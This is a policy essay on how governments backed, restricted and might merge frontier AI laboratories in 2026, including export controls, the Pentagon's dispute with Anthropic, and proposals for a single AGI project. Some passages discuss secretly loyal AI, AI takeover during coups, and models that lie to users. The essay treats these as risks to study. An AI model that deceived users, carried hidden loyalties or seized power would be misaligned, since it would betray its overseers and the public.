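On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, he withdrew them for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted his public explanation, which referred to the bureau's evaluation of the diversion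 risks "now presented" by the models.

A congressional letter of 18 June, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), had questioned what the new use of export controls would mean for other developers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, also sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his powers. Such suits are difficult because the 2018 act exempts export decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. Once Lutnick had withdrawn his letter, a judge also had little left to block, so the government's legal theory may go untested until the government issues another.

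In November the department removed the published export control on model weights, a Biden-era rule that Trump's officials had never enforced. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the change as part of a wider rule on chips and remote computing. Mayer Brown had instead suggested publishing the technical features that make a model a concern. A developer still can't look up the point at which its next model would need a licence.

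### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's first exemption, another developer announced a limited launch at the government's request. ARI identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do, then released it first to a small group of partners, whose names it had given the government.

There was no published order or stated legal basis. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the framework for the June executive order and a repeatable process for later releases. It said it expected broader availability within weeks, but did not say which official had made the request or what would have to happen before the limits ended. The delay was probably brief, because by July Kirgis and colleagues were using a version of GPT-5.6 for one of the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI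 research?* (2026).

OpenAI may have agreed because it shared the government's concern about cyberattacks. It also knew that Anthropic's customers had just spent two weeks without either model. Either way, a voluntary delay is harder to challenge than an order. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 could at least sue the Commerce Department, but those who wanted GPT-5.6 could only complain to OpenAI.

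### Compulsory access without a veto

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act in July 2026. It would require a developer to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, sets out the bill's terms.

The bill would cover any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, on tasks, not just cyberattacks, that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health and safety. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would choose the tests that decide which models qualify, and developers would have to enter those models in a public register.

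For each model, the NSA would get the weights and the software needed to run it. Its experts could then fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards, which they can't do through an ordinary customer account. But one agency would hold copies of the most valuable models in the country, so thieves could steal them all by breaking into one place.

The NSA could give the developer guidance but would have no power of approval. The developer would decide whether to follow the guidance and could release the model on the 22nd day even if the tests were unfinished. The bill has no process for settling disagreements about the results. After a warning and seven days to comply, a developer that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the NSA's guidance. At that minimum rate, a full year of fines would total $36.5 million, which, like New York's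 penalties, is small next to Anthropic's revenue.

King & Spalding thought the bill unlikely to pass in its present form before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The bill's main attraction is that the duty would apply to every developer with a sufficiently capable model, regardless of the company's relationship with the administration.

### Help with exports

The Commerce Department also helps laboratories sell abroad. Under an executive order of July 2025, it set up the American AI Exports Program to promote complete packages of American AI to foreign buyers. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), companies apply in groups, and each group must offer hardware, data systems, models, security and applications.

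If the department selects a package, American diplomats may recommend it to foreign governments, export officials may review its licence applications sooner, and federal lenders may consider financing it. None of these benefits is guaranteed, and members remain subject to antitrust law.

Applicants must disclose who owns and controls the members, their main suppliers, the countries they want to sell to, and how they will protect the systems and comply with export law. The department presumes that the hardware is sufficiently American if at least 51 per cent of its value comes from the United States. American persons or companies must normally own and control at least 51 per cent of the business that owns the model. For an open-weight model, an American company that deploys and supports it can meet this requirement instead. Chinese companies and their models are excluded.

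The department uses no fixed scoring formula and selects any eligible package it considers in the national interest. It asks about cybersecurity but does not require tests for dangerous capabilities. These benefits would have been natural to offer in exchange for such tests.

On 15 November The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick would soon name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (relayed in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*, and Hindustan Times, *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*). The next day the Commerce Department named 33 groups under the export programme, which it now calls the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence". It had received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion,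 Next Steps* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* counts 19 companies leading the 33 groups.

The groups named on 16 November are probably those on the list the Journal had heard about, since the department, the timing and the benefits all match. But three days later, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) still described the naming of the champions as yet to come. If the lists are the same, "national champion" is a journalist's or official's shorthand for a member of a selected group, and the conditions attached to the label are the programme's conditions.

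The programme's rules use "national champion" in nearly the opposite sense. They define a "National Champion Enterprise" as a foreign company that supplies the main hardware or the model in a package for its home country. Mistral could in principle have that status in a package for France, but OpenAI, as an American company, couldn't have it anywhere.

A laboratory can benefit without leading a group. The rules require the largest supplier of each part of a package to be a member, so if OpenAI supplied the main model in a package led by Microsoft, it would have to join. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single foreign deal and offer only the parts the customer needs, which suits a laboratory that sells only models.

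### The Genesis Mission

The government's other main attraction for laboratories is its scientific infrastructure. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which is meant to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers, research data and AI models in one system for scientific work. The next month 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI, signed memoranda of understanding to take part.

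The machines are large. Solstice, a supercomputer that Nvidia and Oracle agreed in October 2025 to build at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is supposed to have 100,000 processors:

100,000 processors × 8,760 hours = 876 million GPU-hours a year

That is almost nine times what EFAI's founders hope to provide. The Department of Energy agreed to host two machines planned with the chipmaker AMD at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, while the companies supplied the equipment and much of the capital. The two sides are to share the computing time. The arrangement gives a company a site and an electricity supply, and the government gets a supercomputer sooner than its own budget would allow.

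What a partner receives and must disclose depends on the agreement it signs. The main forms are older than the Genesis Mission.

| Agreement | What the company receives | What it gives or discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | A basis for later projects, but no promised money or computing | Very little until it signs a further agreement |
| Open research at a public facility | Free use if its proposal succeeds | Publication of the results |
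| Confidential research at a public facility | Use at full cost, and ownership of its data | Enough about the project for officials to approve it |
| Cooperative research agreement | Help from laboratory staff and equipment, and an option to license resulting inventions | A share of the work or cost; the government may use the inventions |

Under a cooperative agreement, the parties can keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years. The order that launched the mission calls for security vetting and rules on trade secrets and shared models. It does not require partners to submit their commercial models for safety testing. The annual progress report it requires goes to the president.

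The Energy Department has much more control over the national laboratories themselves. It owns all 17, and contractors run 16 of them. At Oak Ridge, for example, the contractor is a company formed by the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation. The contractor employs the scientists and manages the work, while the department sets the mission and pays the costs plus a fee that depends on performance. The department can also replace a contractor, as it did at Los Alamos in 2018.

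In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at the nuclear weapons laboratories. The government controlled the computer and could decide who used that copy. OpenAI still owned the model and decided what to release to everyone else.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million and gave similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited using Claude to run fully autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions.

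Each side had a reasonable concern. A military commander does not want a supplier to decide during an operation whether a use is acceptable, and elected officials normally decide what the armed forces may do. Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable to select targets without human control, and that existing law permits forms of surveillance that AI would make far more intrusive. A purchaser that disliked Anthropic's terms could have cancelled the contract and bought a different model.

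On 27 February 2026 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The designation is mainly meant to keep out suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on military systems, and the Pentagon had not publicly applied it to an American company before. Hegseth said that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic, but the formal notice in March covered only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon.

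Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production, to make Anthropic supply the model on their terms. That threat is hard to reconcile with the designation, since it implies that Claude is indispensable to national security, while the designation implies that Claude endangers it.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, and challenges under one of them go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended both Trump's instruction to the agencies and the designation under the first law. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment. On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation under the second law. It accepted that Anthropic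 would probably suffer serious harm, but gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its suppliers during a conflict.

Both rulings were preliminary, and the courts addressed somewhat different questions, so the rulings do not directly contradict each other. Together, they allowed Anthropic to keep working with civilian agencies while the Pentagon continued to exclude it. On the day of Trump's instruction, OpenAI had announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

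### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" (NDTV Profit), but it is voluntary and has no penalties of its own.

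An external auditor could be a real improvement, since California and New York do not require one. The audit's value will depend on who chooses the auditor, what standard they apply and whether anyone outside the company sees the findings. A company that falsely claimed to be keeping its promises could still face action from the Federal Trade Commission for deceiving consumers.

Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*, 2026). As intelligence chief, Clayton can access classified evidence about foreign threats, but the appointment gave him no new legal power to make a company open its records to an auditor.

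### Is this licensing without a statute?

ARI calls the June restrictions a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". The description fits their effect on Anthropic, which needed permission to offer its models to foreigners and in practice could not offer them to anyone. It fits the whole system less well. Under a licensing scheme, developers would know when to apply, what to prove and how long to wait for an answer. In June 2026 developers could not apply for clearance in advance, and the Commerce Department could still restrict a model whose developer had cooperated with the government's testers.

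Officials who defend this discretion can argue that if a newly discovered bypass lets anyone use a model to attack banks or hospitals, a rule that takes months to write will come too late. Publishing the details could also teach attackers the method, and some of the evidence may come from spies. These are good reasons to allow an emergency order with a secret annex, but not to withhold the evidence Anthropic needs to repair its own model or to leave the order without an expiry date.

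The disagreement with Anthropic is narrower than it looks, because the company also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes its position that this should happen through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Congress could let officials suspend a model immediately, require them to give the developer their reasons within days, and end the suspension after two or three weeks unless a judge or an independent panel renewed it. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so they would have fitted within a three-week limit.

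Discretion is riskier when the same officials can also grant favours. Lutnick signed the letter that took Anthropic's models off the market, and his department also chooses which companies get diplomatic help and faster export licences. A laboratory that wants those benefits has a reason to agree to an informal request, even a bad one. The warning that led to the letter came from another company, and without a public procedure outsiders cannot easily judge whether a company could use such a warning to hurt a competitor.

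That concern is more than theoretical. Less than three months before the letter, a judge in the Pentagon dispute found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic. This does not prove that the letter had the same motive. The reported bypass was a plausible reason for it, and Lutnick lifted the restrictions fairly quickly. But Anthropic's customers had to trust that the government was acting in good faith, and so would the customers of the next laboratory to receive a letter.

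## Proposals for a single government-led frontier project

The most complete form of state backing would be a single large frontier project run by one government or several together. The case for such a project grew stronger in June 2026, when the American government restricted Anthropic's newest models and customers in allied countries also lost access, although they had not been accused of anything. As of December 2026, no such project exists. The order that launched the Genesis Mission likened it to the Manhattan Project, but the companies taking part remain separate and still compete.

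Most of the proposals are for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. An American project would merge or close laboratories that already lead the field, while projects for Europe and other middle-sized economies would create a kind of laboratory they lack.

### An American Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. It called for the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the defence secretary to give their supplies priority. The recommendation had no budget and left open whether the companies would keep competing, who would own the model and who could use it.

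The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 per cent of American national income in its peak year. The same share today would be roughly $125 billion a year, which private investors have shown they can raise. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments alone are about seven times that annual sum, so a federal project would mainly change who directs the spending.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson analyse a more specific version in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI. In their version, the government merges the Western projects or closes all but the leading one, leaving a single organisation doing pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. They treat "Western" as nearly the same as "American" because they expect AGI too soon for any country besides the United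 States and China to build it.

Hadshar and Davidson do not think a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of laboratories that can keep up, but a second laboratory can still cover its costs if total revenue is more than twice the cost of training. A government can protect its security interests through contracts and partnerships. If it did merge the laboratories, it could limit the new body to pre-training and safety tests. It could also require the body to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access.

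In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, William MacAskill proposes a joint project between the United States and its allies, modelled on Intelsat, the international body that ran the first global satellite network. A small group of democracies would found the project and vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent, enough to win any decision that needed only a simple majority. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and divide control over its processors and weights.

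### A CERN for AI

Several proposals are named after CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The psychologist Gary Marcus suggested an AI equivalent in 2017, and European researchers, among them Holger Hoos, have campaigned for one since 2018. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank whose later "Frontier AI Initiative" resembles EFAI, published a detailed plan in January 2025. European states would form the core, and other trusted democracies could join. The think tank estimated the cost at roughly €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, mostly for compute, which is about 30 times the funding for EFAI's first phase.

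A CERN for AI would need rules on who may see what, even though its name suggests open access. CERN publishes its results and never had to write such rules, but the developers of a dangerous model would want to keep its weights secret.

### The Oxford blueprint

The most widely signed plan for countries outside the two leading powers came from Oxford in November 2025. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries that have talent, data and computers but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. It does not list the partnership's members. The 29 signatories include Hoos and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI.

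Their economic argument is that training costs the same however many people use the model, whereas the cost of running it rises with use. Countries can therefore share the first cost and each pay for its own use. Starting from Grok 4 in 2025, at $480 million for hardware and electricity, they project the cost of the leading training run t years later as

C(t) = $0.48 billion × 2.4ᵗ

which gives $6.6 billion in 2028. For the leading computing cluster they start at $3 billion and multiply by 1.9 each year, which gives $20.6 billion in 2028. These are prices for one run and one cluster, without salaries, and a frontier laboratory needs several runs and many failed experiments. The blueprint has no total budget. It also quotes much higher forecasts by others, including one of hundreds of billions of dollars for a cluster in 2028, so its own figures are best read as a minimum.

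The partnership would initially get its compute from public machines such as Germany's Jupiter, which has 24,000 processors. Five planned European gigafactories were supposed to add more than 100,000 each by 2027, but that date looks very optimistic because companies were still competing to build them in late 2026. For talent, Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The count includes people who left for California years ago, and where they were born is weak evidence that they would move back.

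Governments would oversee the project, and appointed managers would run it day to day. Members could contribute money, processors, data or people, and might receive licences in proportion. The blueprint leaves members to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish the weights. That is understandable in a document meant to attract governments, but it leaves unsettled how they would get access to the models, which is the main thing they would receive in return for their contributions.

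### Leicht's $500 billion project

The most expensive proposal is Anton Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026), which budgets about $500 billion over four years, though he warns that the details are guesses. Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote it just after the American government shut off Fable 5. He wants the EU, Canada and Australia to start the project and invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, which he expects to hesitate because they depend on American security guarantees.

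| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Processors and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit public opposition, such as energy subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Teams and technology of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Temporary computing until the new centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign coding agents, for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

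The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. At least one is generous. He expects to pay about 150 senior researchers $5 million to $8 million a year, which comes to at most $4.8 billion over four years, yet he allows $10 billion. The difference is trivial beside the cost of the processors. He wants 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell generation:

3,000,000 processors × 8,760 hours ≈ 26 billion GPU-hours a year

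That is about 260 times what EFAI's founders hope for. The founding members would have to pay $125 billion a year for four years. Each year's payment would be about half a per cent of their combined national income, slightly more than the Manhattan Project's share at its peak.

The project would work like a private laboratory, led by about seven founders with pay packages in the hundreds of millions. Each government would appoint a "czar" of ministerial rank to keep politicians and engineers informed about each other's limits. The members' treasuries would own the company and could later sell part of it. A member that left early would forfeit its contribution, a rule meant to stop Washington from buying members off one at a time. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access at a level below the members', without full votes. Leicht wants the project to respond to governments on safety,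 but would give nobody outside it the power to stop a release.

The plan's weakest point is that it aims to end dependence on America but needs American processors to do so. If Washington blocks sales of those processors, Leicht proposes threatening to withhold supplies, above all the Dutch lithography machines that chipmakers use to print the smallest circuits. He hopes that Nvidia, which would suffer most, would lobby for the project. The threat might work once, but it would use up the best bargaining tool these countries have, which could otherwise help them secure access to American models.

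Leicht rejects any smaller project. He argues that if Washington restricts access to the best models, a European laboratory some months behind is no help, and if it doesn't, Europeans can buy American ones. The June 2026 controls fit neither case, because Washington soon lifted them and a slightly worse model would have been a useful fallback in the meantime. Abecassis and colleagues also argue against aiming to trail the frontier, but they expect even a partnership that failed to reach it to leave its members with trained people, data and public computing.

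He doubts that any of this will happen, and says sceptics can take his list of costs as proof that it can't. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which an independent group of experts wrote between May and September, also considers a European frontier project, but focuses on guaranteed access to foreign models because such a project would be extremely expensive.

### Why one project might be safer

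One safety argument for a single project is that competition discourages testing. A laboratory that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to test less than it would like. If only one Western project remained, its managers could take the three months without fear of a domestic rival. This argument supports an American merger but not the Oxford blueprint or Leicht's project, which would each add a competitor, although both might still be worth having for other reasons.

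Hadshar and Davidson expect the benefit of a single project to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can race each other and regulation can slow separate companies. Competition also gives laboratories a reason to expose each other's failures and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Readers challenged this last point in the comments on the online copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*. One had not seen laboratories compete in this way, and later noted that people, including that reader, kept using capable models that plainly lied to them.

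The same reader makes a statistical argument for having few projects. Suppose that each has a probability p of producing a seriously misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and that a single such system is enough for a catastrophe. With n independent projects, the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each project carries a 5 per cent risk, six projects together carry a risk of about 26 per cent. This result depends heavily on the risks being independent. Laboratories that train their models in much the same way will tend to fail together, so the sixth adds little risk. The formula also leaves out the benefits of success. In the same thread, one of the paper's authors replies that a single competent laboratory could find a method the others would copy, or produce evidence of danger that nobody could ignore. The reader thinks attack is easier than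 defence, so a good system built three months before a bad one would not help much. If that is right, the number of projects matters a great deal.

Theft follows similar arithmetic. If a spy has a 50 per cent chance against one project, three equally protected projects give an 87.5 per cent chance of at least one success. Even if the attacker's divided effort cuts the odds to 33 per cent each, the total is 70 per cent. Three laboratories would be as safe as the single one only if the chance against each fell to about 21 per cent:

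1 − (1 − 0.206)³ ≈ 0.5

A single project would be a more attractive target, though, and perhaps a larger one. The thread compares three laboratories of 100 people each with a government crash programme of 1,000, any of whom could be a spy. One author also thinks the American government could protect two to five projects well enough to resist most state attackers. If so, security doesn't require a merger, as long as the government actually supplies that protection.

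### A larger target and a single plan

China might respond to a merger by combining its own laboratories, trying harder to steal the model weights, or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state facing a rival's bid for dominance would sabotage it, first through cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking data centres.

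Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, reach a similar conclusion with a causal diagram. In it, as one state's AI power grows, its adversary gains a reason to attack the processors, electricity, water, data and skilled workers behind it. They cite Iranian drone attacks on data centres as a sign that the threat is no longer hypothetical. Their model doesn't include probabilities, and private laboratories depend on the same vulnerable inputs. Whether a merger would make an attack more likely depends mostly on whether Beijing saw it as a military step.

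With research concentrated in one project, a single mistaken plan can also hold everybody back. Readers of the Forethought paper disagree about whether this happened in nuclear fusion, where governments put most of their money for decades into the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor. One blames this for slow progress, while another replies that the necessary magnets and electronics did not exist yet, so the example is poor evidence either way. Some readers would welcome a slower project because delay gives safety researchers more time. But bureaucracy slows safety work too, and a single project with a faulty testing method has no competitor to reveal the fault.

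### Who could seize power

Hadshar and Davidson conclude, with great uncertainty, that a single project is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. Its managers and the president would control capabilities that nobody else in the West had. They would also lose a commercial reason to share those capabilities, because no competitor would be selling anything similar. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the extreme case, in which AI speeds up its own development so much that whoever builds AGI first effectively becomes a world government.

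*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group might use AI to take over a country. Seizing power has always required cooperation from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that replaced them and obeyed one leader would remove that obstacle. Developers could also make a system secretly loyal to themselves, so that it would serve them at a critical moment even though it was used throughout the government. Finally, a group with exclusive access to the best systems could plan and hack better than everyone else.

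A single project makes exclusive access far easier. It probably also makes secret loyalties easier to hide, because fewer outsiders have the skill and the motive to look for them. On the other hand, as the Forethought paper mentions only in a note, fierce competition gives a chief executive a good excuse for skipping the checks that would reveal a hidden loyalty.

A reply to *AI-enabled coups* gives a good reason to doubt that reducing the risk of people seizing power means accepting more risk of AI seizing it, or vice versa. Someone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust the systems with weapons and networks, and can't easily have other people supervise them. This would make it much easier for a misaligned system to pursue its own goals.

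The obvious remedies are legal limits on what the project may do, outside inspection, and a duty to sell access. Hadshar and Davidson worry that a project could ignore such rules once it was powerful enough, whereas a company that ignores its competitors goes out of business. They suggest that a leading laboratory could instead be required to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model, which would limit its lead without merging the laboratories.

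Sharing control among countries is another check. MacAskill thinks most of the benefit of an international project comes from combining a monopoly on AGI development with limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. He would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes, which would limit its power only if important decisions needed more than a simple majority. Abecassis and colleagues add that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold the technology from everyone else. In the discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, one reader sees shared control as a reason to reject the idea, because a project with many member governments may be unable to stop dangerous technology from spreading.

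### What the precedents have in common with AI

| | Secrecy | Commercial value | Private expertise at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Extreme | Almost none during the war | Companies built the plants; the physics came mainly from universities |
| CERN | Results are public | Small and indirect | Little |
| Intelsat | Ordinary business secrets | High | Substantial, in American telephone and aerospace companies |
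| Frontier AI | High for methods; some developers publish weights | Very high | Nearly all of it |

Like frontier AI development, the Manhattan Project involved military interest, vast cost and the fear that an enemy might get there first. But it had one customer and a definite end, a working bomb, whereas a frontier laboratory has to build the next model as soon as it finishes the last. There was also no industry to take over in 1942, so although the project proves that a government can start such an effort quickly, it offers little guidance on merging five companies that are already building frontier models.

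Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project passed on the bomb's design, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. Secrecy delayed the Soviet bomb somewhat, though by less than American officials had expected. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from nuclear information, although British scientists had helped to build the bomb. An ally that joined an American AI project would want a stronger guarantee of access than Britain got.

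CERN shows that governments can share expensive machines for seventy years without one of them taking control. Each member state has one vote, contributions are based on national income, and the founding convention forbids military work. Agreement is easier when no member expects to profit from the results or use them in war. CERN is also slow, taking 14 years from approving the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 to starting it in 2008. Leicht's project would spend more than fifty times CERN's annual budget.

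In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Hadshar prefer Intelsat as a model because AGI, like satellite communication, will probably have mainly commercial uses. Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964. The American member, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, began with a share of about 61 per cent and managed the system. Later, each member's share depended on how much it used the network. Intelsat connected most of the world before its members privatised it in 2001.

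Intelsat is the best of the three comparisons for ownership and voting, but a poor one for safety. Members of an AI project could copy model weights and pass them on, which Intelsat's members could not do with a satellite. A badly run AI project could also endanger people in a way that a badly run telephone link does not. Finally, the American government had no existing owners to displace in 1964, whereas a comparable AI project would have to buy out or overrule shareholders in some of the world's most valuable companies.

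### The size of the lead

How fast rivals catch up probably matters more than anything else for the safety of a single Western project. A project can stop for testing only as long as its lead lasts. Following Hadshar and Davidson's list of effects, a merger would change the lead in this way:

new lead = old lead + gain from pooled compute − bureaucratic delay − rival's speed-up

Suppose that the American laboratories are 12 months ahead of China, pooling their processors adds 6 months to that lead, bureaucracy takes away 3, and China responds by moving 6 months faster. The lead shrinks to 9 months, and the merger has reduced the time for testing. If China speeds up by only 2 months, the lead grows to 13. Nobody knows these numbers well. Abecassis and colleagues give two figures for how far the best open models trail the closed ones, about three months for certain capabilities and more than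 six overall. If a rival is three months behind, pausing for a year would just let it take the lead. Even a long lead helps only if officials are willing to use it for testing or a pause, which is harder after they have presented the project to voters as a way to beat China.

The case for a merger also assumes that the government can't regulate several laboratories well. Congress could require approval from a central body before anyone trains a much more capable model, which would slow all the laboratories without giving any of them a monopoly. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* uses "centralisation" only for a single project, because a regulator that approves training does not itself possess the model, though some readers would call central approval centralisation too. If a government is too weak or too partisan to regulate five companies, its ownership of one would be worrying,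 although ownership would at least let officials see what the engineers were doing. The writer of a later reply, apparently one of the paper's authors, prefers two projects and expects that to be better than either one or six.

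## What state backing does to competition

Merging the American laboratories would replace several sellers with one, while a successful European project would add a seller. Smaller forms of state backing can also increase or reduce competition. Public money can fund a competitor that private investors would not have financed, or it can help a leading company get further ahead.

### A market of four laboratories

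Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the companies' squared percentage shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal companies score 100. The American merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

Suppose four laboratories hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market. The table shows what happens when state backing moves ten percentage points of market share to one laboratory. Except in the last row, all the other laboratories lose share in proportion to their size.

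| What the state does | Shares afterwards | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 |
| Backs an entrant, which wins 10 per cent | 36, 27, 18, 9, 10 | 2,530 |
| Backs the leader, which grows to 50 per cent | 50, 25, 16.7, 8.3 | about 3,470 |
| Backs the smallest, which grows to 20 per cent | 35.6, 26.7, 17.8, 20 | about 2,690 |
| Backs an entrant that takes everything from the smallest | 40, 30, 20, 0, 10 | 3,000 |

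A state that funds a national model could easily end up paying to replace one small laboratory with another. A subsidised model that is good at Polish, for example, would probably take customers from other small European developers before it took any from OpenAI.

The result also depends on how one defines the market. Sarvam may become a large supplier of voice services in Indian languages and still have almost no effect on a worldwide index. An entrant with 0.1 per cent of the imagined market would lower the index only from 3,000 to 2,994. The index also counts laboratories that share an investor as independent rivals, so it does not measure the effects of common ownership.

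### How public support changes a market

Cheap capital helps most when a company can get little of it elsewhere. If a laboratory borrows €1 billion from the state at 3 per cent when a bank would charge 9 per cent, it saves €60 million a year. That could keep a start-up in business, but it would hardly affect Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion in its listing. The same sum therefore does more for competition when it goes to a newcomer, provided it is enough to build something customers want.

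A state owner may also tolerate losses for longer than a private one. The laboratory can then sell below cost, which benefits customers at first. But an equally good rival without a patient owner may have to leave the market, and investors who foresee this may never finance the rival. This advantage is smaller in AI than in most industries, because private investors have tolerated enormous losses at OpenAI.

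Guaranteed government purchases give a new company revenue and practical experience. PYMNTS's *EU Plans €50 Billion Tech Fund to Compete With US and China* reports that the European Commission has proposed favoring European-controlled businesses in public purchasing as part of its Quantum Act. A similar preference for AI models would help a European entrant by keeping some of its strongest competitors out of the bidding, but public bodies might then pay more for a worse model.

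Giving a lab processors or electricity harms its rivals more directly than giving it money, because a government can borrow more money but can't quickly produce another large grid connection. If Abu Dhabi's AI council gives G42 the next available site and power supply, a competitor has to wait.

All of these mechanisms concern the market for models. The new laboratory still has to buy chips and cloud services, usually from the same few American companies as everyone else. A state-backed project can therefore make the market for models more competitive while giving more business to the dominant supplier of chips or cloud services.

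### Where the sovereign money goes

The CNAS index is the best count of state-backed AI projects. In June 2026, infrastructure made up 59 per cent of its entries, models 32 per cent and data 9 per cent. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

Most of the projects are small. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two thirds of disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders for about 90 per cent. Elsewhere, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, which is too little to train and sell a frontier model.

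The spending figures need some caution because they combine announced plans with signed contracts and money already spent, so any ranking based on them partly reflects promised spending. The method published by CNAS also includes infrastructure projects with as little as $2 million of public money. Where a government discloses no budget, the researchers estimate a project's scale from the hardware or the size of the model.

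More than three fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all the projects have an American partner. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent after the index first appeared in April 2026. This may reflect growing independence, but some governments may not have named their suppliers.

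Many projects also depend on models built by others. Only 21 train one from scratch, though that is more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Of the 25 that disclose which existing model they adapted, 14 used Meta's Llama. If Meta stopped publishing weights, those developers would need another base model for their next versions.

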